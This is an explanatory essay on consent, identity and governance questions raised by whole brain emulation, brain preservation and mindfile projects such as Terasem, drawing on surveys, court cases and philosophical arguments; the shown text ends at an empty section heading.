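# Consent and governance for running copies of human minds

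## What a running copy of a mind would be, and what consent requires

Whole brain emulation, or mind uploading, is a proposal to copy a particular person's brain into software. The emulation would reproduce how that brain works closely enough to think and remember as the person does, and perhaps to feel. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain. Some organisations already preserve human brains in the hope that somebody will, so people are consenting to the first steps of a procedure that nobody can yet complete.

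Medicine has workable rules for who must agree to a procedure and whether they may change their minds. Emulation strains those rules because it creates a second party who does not exist when the source person (the human whose brain is scanned) signs the consent form. This second party is the running copy, which exists once a computer starts executing the emulation. It would remember signing, and might or might not be the person who signed. If it has experiences, it is an emulated person with its own interests, living on machines that an operator controls.

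### From a brain to a running copy

A simulation only has to match a system's outputs, while an emulation has to produce them through the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of detail. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) takes this distinction from a 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Digital duplicates, which are already in use, are AI models that imitate a person from their words and records. If a user asks one about a childhood memory missing from those records, it will most likely make up a plausible answer. An emulation would contain any trace the event left in the brain, and if there was none, it would report having no memory of the event.

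The work would begin, if possible, with recordings of the living brain, because wiring alone does not show how each neuron responds to its inputs. After death, technicians would preserve the brain chemically, remove it and cut it into sections tens of nanometres thick. Electron microscopes would image the sections, software would trace each neuron from one section to the next, and people would correct the mistakes. This process, called a destructive scan, would produce a stored scan, an enormous file that does nothing by itself. To turn the file into a model, engineers would choose equations for the neurons and synapses and fill in the numbers they need. A computer would then run the model in small steps of simulated time, feeding it signals from a real or virtual body and sending its commands back to that body.

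The person being copied might care a good deal about choices that seem purely technical. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, point out that a reconstruction that misses synapses could erase or distort memories, so the copy would wake with something like amnesia. Halving the simulation's time step typically doubles the computing needed. Linssen and Koene expect people and companies to settle such trade-offs differently, with several versions of the same person on offer and perhaps only the rich able to afford the better ones.

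Agreeing to "be uploaded" is vague, because the phrase covers at least six decisions: to scan the brain, to store the scan, to run it, to duplicate it, to pause a running copy and to delete one. Different people may make these decisions, decades apart. A destructive scan can't be repeated or undone. Storing the scan mostly raises questions of privacy and security, but running it may create a subject of experience, so everything the operator does afterwards carries a different moral weight. Duplicating a running copy might create another person and deleting one may be killing, whereas duplicating a stored scan only takes up disk space and deleting a spare is routine. The closest medical equivalent to pausing a copy is anaesthesia, except that an operator could leave the copy paused for forty years without it noticing that any time had passed.

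### Where the science stands

Mapping brains is quickly getting cheaper. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the first connectome, or complete wiring diagram, cost about $16,500 per neuron for the worm *C. elegans*, which has roughly 300 neurons. Recent work on zebrafish larvae costs about $100 per neuron. The team's short summary, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), extends the trend to about $1 per neuron by 2030 and gives budgets of $1 billion for a mouse connectome and $100 billion for a human one. The human figure depends heavily on that extrapolation. At $100 per neuron, mapping the roughly 86 billion neurons in a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a fish larva. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to its synapses is about a cubic millimetre of cortex, in which people have fully checked 104 of roughly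 16,000 neurons.

Recording neural activity is further behind. Nobody has recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal's brain individually and at once. The closest attempts reach about 80 percent of the brain in zebrafish larvae and half the neurons in *C. elegans*. For whole mammalian brains the obstacles are physical, and Zanichelli and colleagues expect them to last. Their strategy is to learn how structure predicts function in small animals, then apply the rule to larger brains. A human emulation made this way would be based partly on measurements of the source's brain and partly on educated guesses, and a consent form would have to include that fact.

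Fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. According to the summary, emulations of animals with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade, at a cost in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. A human emulation would need a coalition on the scale of CERN, in a decade or more.

In March 2026, the start-up Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly walking, grooming and feeding beside a flickering picture of a brain. Its chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced, "We've uploaded a fruit fly." About two weeks later, the essay *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explained what the system did. An event in the virtual world, such as a leg touching sugar, activated sensory neurons in an existing model of the fly's brain, made of about 140,000 simplified neurons. The model ran for 15 milliseconds. Eon's software then read a few hand-picked output neurons and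 turned their activity into commands like "walk forward" or "groom", which body controllers already built by other researchers carried out. The essay's main objection is that a short script of if-then rules could replace the brain model and the video would look much the same.

Eon conceded much of this in its technical write-up. Kenneth Hayworth, who heads the Brain Preservation Foundation and advises Eon privately, had warned the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence, according to Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?*.

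A result from October 2026 is much better evidence because it includes the control that Eon's video lacked. In *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026) modelled the brain and nerve cord of one female fly, 172,433 neurons in all, without training the network. In a simulated body, the network reached 95 percent of 32 odour sources. When the researchers shuffled the wiring but kept each neuron's number of connections, it reached only 18 percent. So the particular wiring matters, even though a fixed rule still converted the firing of leg neurons into steps.

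The experiments also showed what a wiring diagram leaves out. One link in the escape pathway stayed inactive until the researchers added a stand-in for an electrical synapse by hand. An odour activated 68 percent of the cells in the simulated fly's learning centre, compared with 5 to 10 percent in a real fly. Of 15 pathways with a known role, seven passed their tests outright.

These results do not transfer directly to people. Mineault's *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) notes that fly brains are much alike from one individual to the next and that their wiring drives their function, while in mammalian cortex function depends much more on learning. An upload is supposed to keep what a particular person has learned. The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* (2026) makes the memories of an individual one test of a real upload, and none of these fly models has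 passed it. Passing that test would also change the consent questions from ones about research data, which a generic model of a human brain would raise, to ones about the person whose memories the model carried.

### What consent requires

Informed consent, as medicine and research ethics use the term, has four elements. The person must have the capacity to decide. They must be told what the procedure involves, including its risks and the alternatives. They must understand what they are told, and they must agree voluntarily, without coercion or manipulation. A research volunteer can generally withdraw consent at any point without giving a reason, but withdrawal applies only to what happens next, so leaving a drug trial does not remove the doses already taken.

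For a healthy adult considering a scan, disclosure is a much harder requirement to meet than capacity. Nobody can give a success rate for a procedure that has never been performed, or name the operator who will hold the file in 2090. A consent form could state that these facts are unknown, and adults do consent to large unknowns in first-in-human trials. But doctors in those trials can monitor the volunteer and stop. After a destructive scan, the source can no longer speak, so any withdrawal of consent has to come from earlier instructions, a representative or the copy.

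*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (2025), a survey of people who work on long-term preservation of the body or brain, quotes a respondent who observed that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would, by definition, still be enthusiastic. The copy's approval would therefore be evidence that the copying had worked, but very weak evidence that making the copy was right, and an objection would be more informative.

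It is also doubtful whether a copy's consent would be voluntary. One concern in the same survey is that whoever controls the system running a mind might not care about the mind's interests. An operator who could restart a copy from the same saved state and rephrase the question until it said yes would not have obtained consent in any sense that medicine recognises.

### Whether the copy is the source

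*The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir, 2024) separates three questions: whether artificial parts can reproduce what a nervous system does, whether the result would be conscious, and whether it would be the same person as the original. If the answer to the first is yes, what the person being copied is consenting to depends on the answers to the other two.

Walker (2011), in *Personal Identity and Uploading*, argues for a version of the view that the source survives as the copy. In Walker's thought experiment, a stroke will take many of a person's memories and much of their intelligence within twelve hours. Aliens offer to make a perfect replica with healthy arteries, but only one of the two bodies may live on. Walker stipulates that the choice is selfish. Most of the people Walker asked would rather the replica survived, and Walker concludes that memory and character matter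 more to survival than a particular body does.

On this account, a person is something like *Hamlet*. The play survives although Shakespeare's manuscript is long gone, because a play is a type that can have many tokens. Uploading likewise preserves the person as a type, even though the original token is lost. An informal poll about a biological replica is weak support for a conclusion about software, though Walker argues that the change of material makes no difference if we assume that computers can be conscious.

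On this view, the source is like a patient choosing a drastic treatment with no track record. They consent as any patient would, by weighing the risks to themselves, and whoever wakes up is still the patient, with the right to refuse what comes next. The analogy fails when there are two copies. Both could truthfully say "I agreed to this", and if one wanted to go on and the other wanted both deleted, the original consent would not settle whose wishes to follow.

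Some people would accept having their neurons replaced one at a time but would refuse to have their brain scanned and copied. Wiley and Koene (2015), in *The Fallacy of Favoring Gradual Replacement Mind Uploading Over Scan-and-Copy*, think this preference is confused. They imagine a third procedure that replaces every neuron at the same instant. It differs from scan-and-copy only in how far the new brain is from the old one, and from gradual replacement only in speed. Gradual replacement would take about 1,000 days at 1,000 neurons a second. They see no distance or speed at which it becomes reasonable to say the person has died, so they conclude that either both procedures preserve the person or neither does.

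In *Selective Optimism about Mind-Uploading*, Weber replies that speed does matter, and the reply contains a good argument that a scanned copy is someone new. A tree survives losing its leaves each year, but instantly replacing all its cells would produce a new tree. Weber's deeper reason is that a lasting object's earlier states cause its later ones from within. If craftsmen rebuilt a crumbled Michelangelo statue exactly from its dust, they would have made a replica. A brain that engineers build from scan data looks like a replica too. Walker would presumably answer that people are more like plays than statues. No experiment could decide between the two views, since the copy would give the same testimony either way.

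If the copy is a new person, the source is deciding for someone else. Prospective parents do that too, but their child is not born with a memory of having agreed. The copy would remember agreeing, even though the source made the decision. The source could still consent to the scan and the storage, as things done to their own brain, and to their own death if they were alive when scanned. But they could not commit the copy to a lifetime of unpaid work, and an instruction to delete it after a year would be an order to end another person's life.

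The number of copies may settle which of these situations the source is in. Weir describes the philosopher Derek Parfit's favoured view, that a future person is you if they, and nobody else, are psychologically continuous with you. On this view, a single upload would be the source. If the operator starts a second, neither upload is the source, because they are two people and the source was one. Parfit thought it absurd to dread the second upload and concluded that identity is not what matters. On a consent form, permission to run a copy is still incomplete until the source has also decided about duplicates.

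Enthusiasts want to upload so that they will still be there afterwards. Weir also argues that this wish makes sense only if identity is a deep, all-or-nothing fact. Yet enthusiasts usually think uploading would work because identity is just a pattern, which would mean there is no such deep fact. A source who relies on both ideas may not have understood the offer, even if someone carefully explained the technology.

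A running copy might also not be conscious at all. John Searle's Chinese Room argument, as Walker summarises it, is that a computer can never consciously think merely by running a program, and running a program seems to be all that an emulation does. A common reply, which *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) presents as an objection to answer, is that replacing one neuron with a chip that does the same job would leave consciousness unchanged, so replacing every neuron this way, one at a time, would too. The reply is strong but not conclusive, because many negligible changes can add up to a large one.

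In the survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), the median expert gave a 90 percent probability that computers capable of subjective experience are possible in principle. This does not show that any given emulation would have subjective experience, so proposals to protect emulated people have to start from that uncertainty.

If a copy has no experience, running, pausing or deleting it does not harm the copy. Only the source's data and likeness are at stake, but the risks to them are serious. *Identity from the Outside* (2026), a paper on AI personality clones, counts deep biographical records among the most identifying data and lists impersonation, fraud and the revocation of consent among the risks. A working emulation could presumably reveal even more than such records, because it could answer questions whose answers the source never wrote down. Consent would then resemble permission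 to use a private diary, and the source could withdraw it almost completely if the operator erased every copy and none had leaked.

Courts would have to decide cases before philosophers agree about any of this, and perhaps they could do so without that agreement. Bamford and Danaher (2017), in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human*, distinguish the first-person question of whether I will continue to exist from the third-person question of whether others should give the copy the source's roles, rights and duties. They argue that identity is largely a social construct. This claim is most convincing for the third-person question, since a person holds a legal status, like the office of prime minister, only while others accept the rules that confer it.

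Walker gives a reason for the law to adopt continuity, treating a replica as the same person as its source. If every replica were legally a new person, a murderer could escape guilt by stepping into the machine. But a rule that makes the copy answer for the source's crimes would also seem to bind it to the source's contracts, including any with the operator. The copy would then need a right to withdraw from an agreement that, in law, it had made itself. Treating it as a new person would free it from the contract, but it would start without property or family.

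## Brain preservation and the consent given before death

Several hundred people are already in storage in the hope of revival, and thousands more have signed up (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, *Physician estimates of the feasibility of preserving the dying for future revival*, 2026). In cryonics, the older method, technicians replace the blood with chemicals that limit ice formation and then cool the body, or only the head, to about −196°C. The Cryonics Institute in Michigan, which stores more than 250 people, charges $28,000 to $45,000 (Costandi, *Afterlife*, 2026). A newer method starts by pumping in aldehydes, which bind the brain's proteins in place. Nobody has revived a person preserved by either method.

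People whose brains have been preserved are legally dead. In the United States, they have donated their bodies through the same kind of anatomical gift that supplies medical schools. *Donaldson v. Van de Kamp* (Pommer, 1993) describes a 1992 California ruling that stopped health officials from interfering with people who had named the cryonics organisation Alcor as the recipient. The officials had asked what would happen to a revived person's estate, and whose identity a revived head would have. The judges were confident that future officials would be "far wiser than we" and left such questions to them.

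An Iowa appeals court upheld a dead man's arrangement with Alcor over his siblings' objections. Alcor admitted that the body had been buried too long for the procedure to work, but the court declined to make the scientific and philosophical judgments needed to call the case pointless. *Court Upholds Head-Freezing Contract*, from the Iowa State University Center for Agricultural Law and Taxation, notes that the judges gave great weight to the man's wishes. A signed agreement can therefore protect a person against their relatives, but it offers less protection against the organisation that receives the body, since a gift normally gives the recipient control.

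### What a member signs

The American Cryonics Society's *Consent for Cryopreservation* is a five-page form with 17 clauses. Members agree to transfer their remains to the Society for an "experimental procedure", in the hope that future medicine will restore their "life, identity, and health".

The disclosure of physical damage is thorough. Even in the best conditions, the brain will probably go 6 to 10 minutes without adequate blood flow before anyone can start limiting the harm. The accepted limit for recovery without neurological damage is 4 to 6 minutes. Freezing may tear nerve tracts, open millimetre-wide cracks in the brain and strip away proteins that perhaps encode memory. Members also accept that the procedure's chance of success is unknown and that perhaps nobody will ever try to revive them.

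Clause 10 covers life after revival, which ordinary surgical consent forms don't address. The risks it lists include amnesia, grief, culture shock and poverty. Members also accept that they might lose their freedom or wake up in debt, and that future technology might give other people access to their memories. Other clauses concern the time before death. Members can't be organ donors, some doctors may refuse to treat them, and their representatives may request uncomfortable life support to keep them alive until the preservation team arrives.

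The Society keeps wide discretion over what happens next. Clause 4 lets it attempt revival when, in its "best judgment", revival is technically and financially possible and in the member's best interests, unless the member's separate application provides otherwise. Clause 3 authorises cloning, replacing any body part and transplanting the central nervous system into a host body. In an emergency, the board may convert a whole-body member to head-only storage. No clause explains how anyone would assess a member's best interests, or how a member could cancel.

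No clause in the form mentions emulation, scanning or duplication. Someone who wanted to run a member's brain as software might rely on clause 3, which allows "any other ancillary procedures" thought necessary for restoration. But the rest of the form suggests a narrower reading. Clause 5 permits only non-destructive testing, clause 4 is about reviving the member's "human bodily remains", and clause 14 warns members who choose head-only storage that they will depend on regrowing a body or being attached to one. The form therefore doesn't seem to me to authorise emulation, but a successor organisation with a scanner and a shrinking budget would have strong reasons to read clause 3 broadly.

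The gap matters because emulation may be the first revival method available. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* reports a survey sent to 46 people, 22 of whom answered between April and June 2025. Fourteen expected emulation to become available before any way of repairing the original tissue. On average, they gave emulation a 62 percent chance of ever being technically able to revive someone preserved by 2025, compared with 53 percent for rebuilding the brain with molecular machines and 23 percent for repairing it cell by cell.

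Respondents to the survey also said whether an emulation, done as well as possible, would count as revival for them personally. Thirteen mostly or fully expected it would, three leaned that way, one was unsure, one leaned against, and four mostly or fully expected it would not. Overall, 73 percent at least leaned towards revival and 23 percent at least leaned against. The group was small and had a professional stake in the field. In an earlier survey of cryonicists, which the paper cites, only about half were willing to regard an emulation as themselves in the ways that matter.

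For members who doubt that a copy would be the same person, a destructive scan could be what kills them. Many people in the field hold that a person is not truly dead while the brain still contains recoverable memories and personality. On that view, a well-preserved member still has a chance of survival, and slicing up the brain ends that chance unless the copy is the same person. Scanning would not legally count as killing, because a doctor certified the death long before. A member who holds this view needs a way to refuse scanning in advance, but the Society's form has no box for it.

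### Nectome and the planned death

Nectome, a start-up founded by Aurelia Song, proposes to ask clients for consent before they die. It described its procedure in *Less Dead* in March 2026. Song's experiments suggested that the brain is preserved well only if the procedure begins within twelve minutes of death and the death is quick, because a slow death damages the brain before the heart stops. Nectome therefore won't respond to emergencies. A terminally ill client would travel to a centre in Oregon, spend a few days there with family, and have a medically assisted death. Once the client was legally dead, staff would pump fixative through the blood vessels, followed by chemicals that prevent ice from forming. The body could then stay at room temperature for months, long enough for an open-casket funeral, before being stored at −32°C.

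Nectome says that this preserves every synapse, and an earlier version of the method won a prize in 2018 for preserving a pig's brain. Any conclusion that it also preserves a person's memories is an inference from current neuroscience. Costandi reported that, as of October 2026, Nectome was still not providing the service for which Sam Altman, now head of OpenAI, had paid a $10,000 deposit in 2018.

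The plan legally depends on keeping two steps separate. The client dies under an assisted-dying law, and Nectome then treats a dead body. Each step has its own legal basis, but the client's reasons for choosing an assisted death depend on the preservation that follows. Someone who wants to live might choose to die several weeks early to get a better-preserved brain, and would lose those weeks for nothing if the preservation failed.

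In *Our Vision*, the Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit that promotes preservation research, takes no position on assisted dying itself, but argues that patients who qualify for it should be able to combine it with brain preservation. It calls the combination a new category of assisted dying, with additional moral hazards, that will need new processes for informed consent and oversight. Regulators would examine the patient's mental state, the information given to the patient, the company's claims and the procedure itself. The Foundation also wants people to consider earlier deaths in special cases, such as Alzheimer's disease, where waiting destroys what the patient hopes to save.

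It does not say what the new consent process would involve. A doctor with no stake in the sale could start by asking whether the patient would still choose to die on that date if preservation were certain to fail. A patient who answered no would be staking their remaining life on the company's claims, and would need a much fuller account of the evidence for them.

Nectome's sales model adds a risk that people will feel pressured to consent. Buyers pay in advance and can later transfer the place to anyone, so one person may pay for a procedure that requires another to die at a planned time. A prospective buyer who commented on the announcement gave the price as $100,000. Nectome promises to discuss preferences with the person it will preserve, but a dying parent might find it hard to refuse such an expensive gift.

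Two of those preferences go well beyond the Society's form. Clients can say whether Nectome, if it is about to lose custody of their body, should cremate them or try to have someone else keep them preserved. They can also forbid destructive uploading, allow it only after 100 years if nothing else has worked, or allow it only once 1,000 people have tried it and liked the result. The last condition offers less protection than it seems to, since copies of enthusiasts would probably approve anyway. Neither preference covers how many copies an operator may run.

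Recording one's wishes about revival doesn't guarantee that anyone will follow them. The Foundation calls on legislators to create a legal right to have these wishes enforced, including a right to refuse revival in circumstances listed beforehand. It also wants people to be able to choose partial revival, in which they donate their memories without a self-aware person being brought back.

*Setting standards for brain preservation quality* sets out the Foundation's more immediate project, accreditation. Providers would prove their method on large animals or donated human brains, register each human case in advance and have the results published. This would help patients judge a company's claims about tissue quality, but it would not control what anyone did with the tissue a century later, and the Foundation acknowledges that it has no legal power over providers. The field is also very small.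 Song helped found Eon Systems, the company behind the virtual fly, and still advises it. She has asked the Foundation's head, Kenneth Hayworth, to be heavily involved in certifying Nectome. Hayworth has publicly criticised Eon's upload claim, which is some reassurance that these ties don't guarantee a favourable verdict.

### Starting before death

Laboratories preserve brains best when they start while the animal is deeply anaesthetised and its heart is still beating. In a person, preservation done this way would cause death, as would a destructive scan of a living brain. A 1992 California case shows that a patient's consent changes little about this.

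Thomas Donaldson was a 46-year-old mathematician with an inoperable brain tumour, diagnosed in 1988. Doctors expected it to kill him by August 1993, after destroying much of the brain he hoped to preserve. He asked the courts to declare that he had a constitutional right to be frozen while still alive, with other people's help. Failing that, he would take a lethal dose of drugs, and his co-plaintiff, Carlos Mondragon, would advise him on how to shorten the delay before freezing. They also wanted protection from prosecution and an order preventing an autopsy. A trial judge turned them down in September 1990, as Reason's *Chilling Effect* (1991) reported.

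The California Court of Appeal ruled against them too, in *Donaldson v. Lungren* (1992), also known as *Donaldson v. Van de Kamp*. The judges accepted that competent patients may refuse treatment even if they will die as a result. They based that right partly on informed consent, since a right to agree implies a right to decline. Donaldson argued that the state had only an abstract interest in keeping a dying man alive. The judges replied that the state could assert a general interest in preserving life, as well as interests in preventing suicide and protecting the integrity of medicine. They also distinguished between ending life support and inflicting deadly harm. Donaldson had no life support to refuse, and his plan required someone else to kill him.

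By the same reasoning, even fully informed consent would not make it lawful for a company to scan a volunteer's living brain destructively. But the judges decided only that the constitution gave Donaldson no such right, so legislators could still create one. Pommer thought a similar balancing of interests could justify freezing before death in some circumstances, though legislation would be better.

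California has since legalised assisted dying for competent patients with less than six months to live. Donaldson would not have qualified in 1990, when he had a prognosis of about three years. The tumour went into remission and he lived until 2006, more than a decade longer than the prognosis he gave the court. The ruling may not have saved him those years, because, as the Cryonics Archive's *The Thomas Donaldson Case* points out, he wanted the right in case the tumour started growing again.

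Other patients have hastened their deaths by legal means. Kim Suozzi, who learned at 22 that she had brain cancer, stopped eating and drinking, died 11 days later and was cryonically preserved in 2013. Minerva and Sandberg (2017), in *Euthanasia and Cryothanasia*, argue that ending a life to preserve it is ethically different from euthanasia because the aim is to live longer. They consider this choice rational when *R* is less than *p* × *G*, where *R* is the number of good years the patient would give up, *p* is the chance of success and *G* is the number of good years the patient would gain from revival.

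With a 1 percent chance of ten extra years, a patient should give up at most a tenth of a year, or about five weeks. With a 1 percent chance of 80 extra years, the limit is 0.8 years. The paper gives eight years for the second case, an arithmetic error that is serious for anyone using the rule to choose a date.

Many American doctors are open to starting brain preservation before the patient's heart stops. In October 2025, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 334 US physicians online, 150 of them in primary care and the rest specialists. One question described a patient who had requested preservation, taken an assisted-dying drug and lost consciousness. When asked whether it should be legal to begin preservation before the heart stops, 44.3 percent said yes and 28.8 percent said no. More of them, 68 percent, supported starting after death, and 70.7 percent would allow doctors to give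 a dying patient an anti-clotting drug purely to improve the preservation. The researchers know of no country that permits preservation to start before cardiac arrest.

The same physicians gave a median estimate of 25.5 percent for success, but that number would mislead patients if a company printed it on a consent form. The physicians were estimating how likely it was that enough information for memory and personality remained, assuming that preservation began within minutes and that scans and biopsies had shown the brain to be intact down to its synapses. A patient's chance of revival also depends on the storage organisation surviving, the technology being developed and somebody choosing to use it. Asked more generally whether preservation could allow some form of revival, 47 percent of the physicians found the idea implausible and 27.9 percent found it plausible. Two of the survey's three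 authors work for organisations in the field, and the survey did not vary the order of its questions to check whether this affected the answers.

### A dying child's wish

In England, people have less legal control over their bodies after death than the Iowa ruling might suggest. The leading example is Jackson's judgment in *Re JS (Disposal of Body)* (2016), also known as *JS v M and F*. JS, a 14-year-old girl dying of a rare cancer, had researched cryonics online and asked to be frozen and sent to the United States. "I want to have this chance," she wrote. Her grandparents had raised the £37,000 needed, about ten times the price of an average funeral.

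Her mother agreed, but her father, who had not seen her in person since 2008, at first did not. He worried that even if the treatment worked, she might wake in 200 years with no relatives and perhaps no memories, "in a desperate situation", aged 14 and in a foreign country. He later said he respected her decision, then agreed to it on conditions, including that he could see her body, which JS did not want.

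Jackson accepted that JS had the capacity to bring the case, and her social worker was satisfied that nobody had steered her. But under a rule from 1882, a dead body is not property and nobody can dispose of their own body by will. The executor or administrator of the estate decides what happens to it, and the dead person's wishes are relevant but not binding. An adult could at least have appointed an executor who shared her wishes. Children can't make wills, so Jackson tried only to remove that disadvantage, by making the mother sole administrator and barring the father from interfering.

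Jackson decided only which parent would make the arrangements. He did not order anyone to freeze JS or rule on whether cryonics works or whether her wish was sensible, and he denied that the case set a precedent for other hospitals or courts. Nobody had to establish whether JS understood what revival might be like, or who would be responsible for her if it happened, and her father's worry about that remained unanswered.

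JS died on 17 October 2016, knowing that her wish would be carried out. The hospital later complained that her mother had been preoccupied with the arrangements on JS's last day, and that the volunteers who prepared the body were under-equipped and disorganised and had pressured staff to allow procedures nobody had agreed to. Jackson made no findings on this because he had heard only one side, but he suggested that cryonics might need proper regulation. The Human Tissue Authority, which regulates the storage and use of human tissue, had already advised that the process fell outside its remit.

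### Autonomy and the unknown operator

Cerullo (2016), in *The Ethics of Exponential Life Extension through Brain Preservation*, argues that ordinary medical ethics already covers the choice to have one's brain preserved. If clinical trials have shown that a procedure preserves the brain's wiring, and a patient is convinced that emulation would continue their identity and consciousness, then preservation is a life-saving treatment for that patient. Patients are entitled to accept or refuse such treatments, and only serious harm to society could justify stopping them. Cerullo considers unequal access, overpopulation, social pressure and the hoarding of wealth, and finds none serious enough. Cerullo adds that if society never revives someone, they are no worse off than if they had not chosen preservation.

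This argument is persuasive as a defence of preserving and storing a brain after natural death. The patient is dying anyway, and the hope may comfort them, as it did JS. But the patient is "no worse off" only if nobody revives them. An operator could make an emulated person work without pay, or experiment on them, and the person would have no means of escape. If the copy really would be the patient, as Cerullo's second assumption holds, then the patient would be the one who suffers from whatever the operator does to it.

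Minerva and Sandberg's rule has the same flaw, because it counts only good years after revival. A fuller version would subtract *q* × *B*, where *q* is the chance of a terrible revival and *B* is the number of terrible years, each bad enough to cancel a good one. A 1 percent chance of 80 good years adds 0.8 years, but a 0.1 percent chance of 1,000 terrible years subtracts a full year, so the gamble is bad even for somebody with no life left to lose. These numbers are invented, and optimists could also invent thousands of good years. Nobody can supply better numbers, because the answer depends on the conduct of an operator who doesn't exist yet.

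Cerullo could reply that patients often consent to risks nobody can quantify and, fairly, that the Society's form discloses the risks of lost freedom and exposed memories. But patients don't usually have to investigate their surgeon's character, because licensing boards, courts and the option of leaving provide much of the protection they need. Someone who consents to revival by an unknown operator has none of these safeguards. Minerva and Sandberg describe preservation before natural death as "a radical surrender of control to future generations", though they say this to defend such patients against the charge of wanting too much control.

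A patient could give narrower consent, agreeing to storage now but forbidding anyone to run their brain until the law protects emulated people, an independent body can inspect the operator, and the copy can have itself stopped. Those conditions may never be met, and some people would rather risk being run without them than risk never being run. The Society's form allows conditions like these, because whatever the member wrote in their application overrides its revival clause, but it names nobody to enforce them after the member's death.

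## The Terasem experiment and ethics review for a mind that does not yet exist

The cryonics form never mentions emulation, but Terasem, a non-profit co-founded by the American lawyer and entrepreneur Martine Rothblatt, has been asking people about something close to it for nearly twenty years. It invites anyone to upload a record of their life and asks whether they consent to being revived from it as software. The record, called a mindfile, holds diaries, photographs, videos and answers to questionnaires. Since nobody scans a brain, the result would ordinarily count as a digital duplicate, though Rothblatt thinks it could be much more than that.

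Rothblatt (2008), in *An Experiment to Test the Ability of Digitally-Stored Mindfiles*, proposes that the right software, which she calls mindware, can regenerate a person's consciousness from a mindfile of stored "reflections of consciousness". A trial version would read the mindfile, work out settings for that person's ways of thinking and feeling, and merge the settings with the file. The programmers would revise the mindware until the result showed autonomy, then look after its needs and prepare it for testing.

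Terasem's first website, CyBeRev, offered people making a mindfile more than 100,000 questions by the sociologist William Sims Bainbridge. In Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness, Vol. 13, Iss. 2* (2025), Ruben Novoa, a neuroradiologist and Terasem official, recommends working on a mindfile for 20 minutes a day for about five years, or roughly 600 hours. He prefers short clips of everyday behaviour to holiday footage and suggests adding the views of friends and relatives.

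Outside views are useful because people don't describe themselves neutrally. Bainbridge's article in Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness, Vol. 11, Iss. 1* (2023) reports on 5,081 Americans who used a phone app to rate 100 traits for how good each one is and how well it described them. The two ratings were positively correlated for all ten traits that Bainbridge examines closely, with correlations as high as 0.64. This may be because people come to admire their own traits, but if they instead claim traits they admire, a mind built from their answers would be modeled partly on the person they wished they were.

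In Rothblatt's test of success, two psychologists would each interview the living person for 25 hours over a year, and another two would later do the same with the software. If the teams compared notes and agreed, with a probability above 80 percent, that they had met the same consciousness, the software would count as the person's continuation. By 2012 Rothblatt had changed the first half of the test so that psychologists would review the person's digitised interactions.

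The 80 percent figure comes from questionnaires about self-consciousness, on which people's scores two weeks apart correlate at about 0.8. That correlation is not the probability that a person will get the same score again, and it doesn't measure how well the test tells one person from another. The design also lacks a control. An actor who had studied the mindfile for a year might satisfy the psychologists, and so might a language model with access to it, whether or not the model was conscious.

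Nobody has been able to run the test because, as Novoa puts it, "no true MindWare currently exists". In 2024, developers finished merging CyBeRev into a second site, LifeNaut, where anyone can still make a mindfile for free. According to Live Forever Club's *Terasem Movement Foundation (TMF)*, Terasem's two main organisations merged in 2021, which left the foundation in Vermont looking after the files. Terasem's *Journal of Personal Cyberconsciousness, Volume 14, Issue 1* (2026) is mostly about space travel and includes no results from the experiment.

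Rothblatt was ahead of the cryonics organisations on consent. She thought it "quite wrong and inappropriate" to attempt a revival without the donor's specific informed consent, and CyBeRev also asked donors whether they wanted to be moved into a new body when that became possible. But nobody would ask the new mind for its consent. Researchers would test it "in accordance with its informed consent", as Rothblatt put it, although the donor would have given that consent, perhaps decades earlier. She argued that the project wasn't harming any "cyber patient", because none existed yet. Even so, her 2012 paper, *The Terasem Mind Uploading Experiment*, recommends better attention to informed consent in case consciousness does emerge in the software.

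### Consent by proxy

Rothblatt gives a fuller answer in *Creating Ethical Beings Ethically*, an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies. Nobody can consent to being created, since they would have to exist first. Somebody else must decide for them, as parents do when they agree to an experimental treatment for a newborn. This proxy has to put the new mind's interests ahead of the experiment's success. Rothblatt would give this role to an ethics review board, or to a guardian such as a lawyer or a "certified cyberpsychiatrist".

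Developers would build the new mind in separate parts, starting with the ability to reason, then the emotions, then the donor's memories and habits of thought. They would need the board's approval before connecting the parts, the step Rothblatt expects to produce consciousness. At first the board might allow a brief connection between small portions of each part, much as drug companies start with a tiny dose. It would allow more if the subject showed no pain or fear. If instruments detected serious distress, staff would put the mind into "sleep-mode".

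Rothblatt expects engineers to verify that the feelings are real at a stage when, she believes, there is no self to feel them. She relies on a view she attributes to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that pain without a self is not suffering and that most animals therefore can't suffer. Many scientists who study animals would reject that view. If they are right, the worst suffering could happen before anyone asks the board for permission.

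Switching on a mind in stages also requires software with separable parts. In an emulation copied from a brain, the same network would produce the person's reasoning and feelings and store their memories, so it is hard to see how an operator could switch on a tenth of the person's consciousness.

Rothblatt also argues, like Walker, that the copy would be the same person as its source. If so, the donor's consent would be enough, and the procedure would be no more objectionable than "one, two or twenty-two plastic surgeries". But that consent is valid only if the copying works. By Rothblatt's own standard, a mind that failed the psychologists' test would not have been shown to be the donor, and it might be a different person, for whom nobody had consented. Early attempts are the most likely to fail, so even people who share her view of identity would need a proxy to consent for the minds those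 attempts produce.

In practice, she expects regulators to see the early minds as "just code", so the first ones will probably arise with little or no formal protection. She thinks the ethics of developing such minds will be "a moot point" once people accept that they are conscious. The question might still matter to the early minds, particularly any that had suffered.

### What research rules would require

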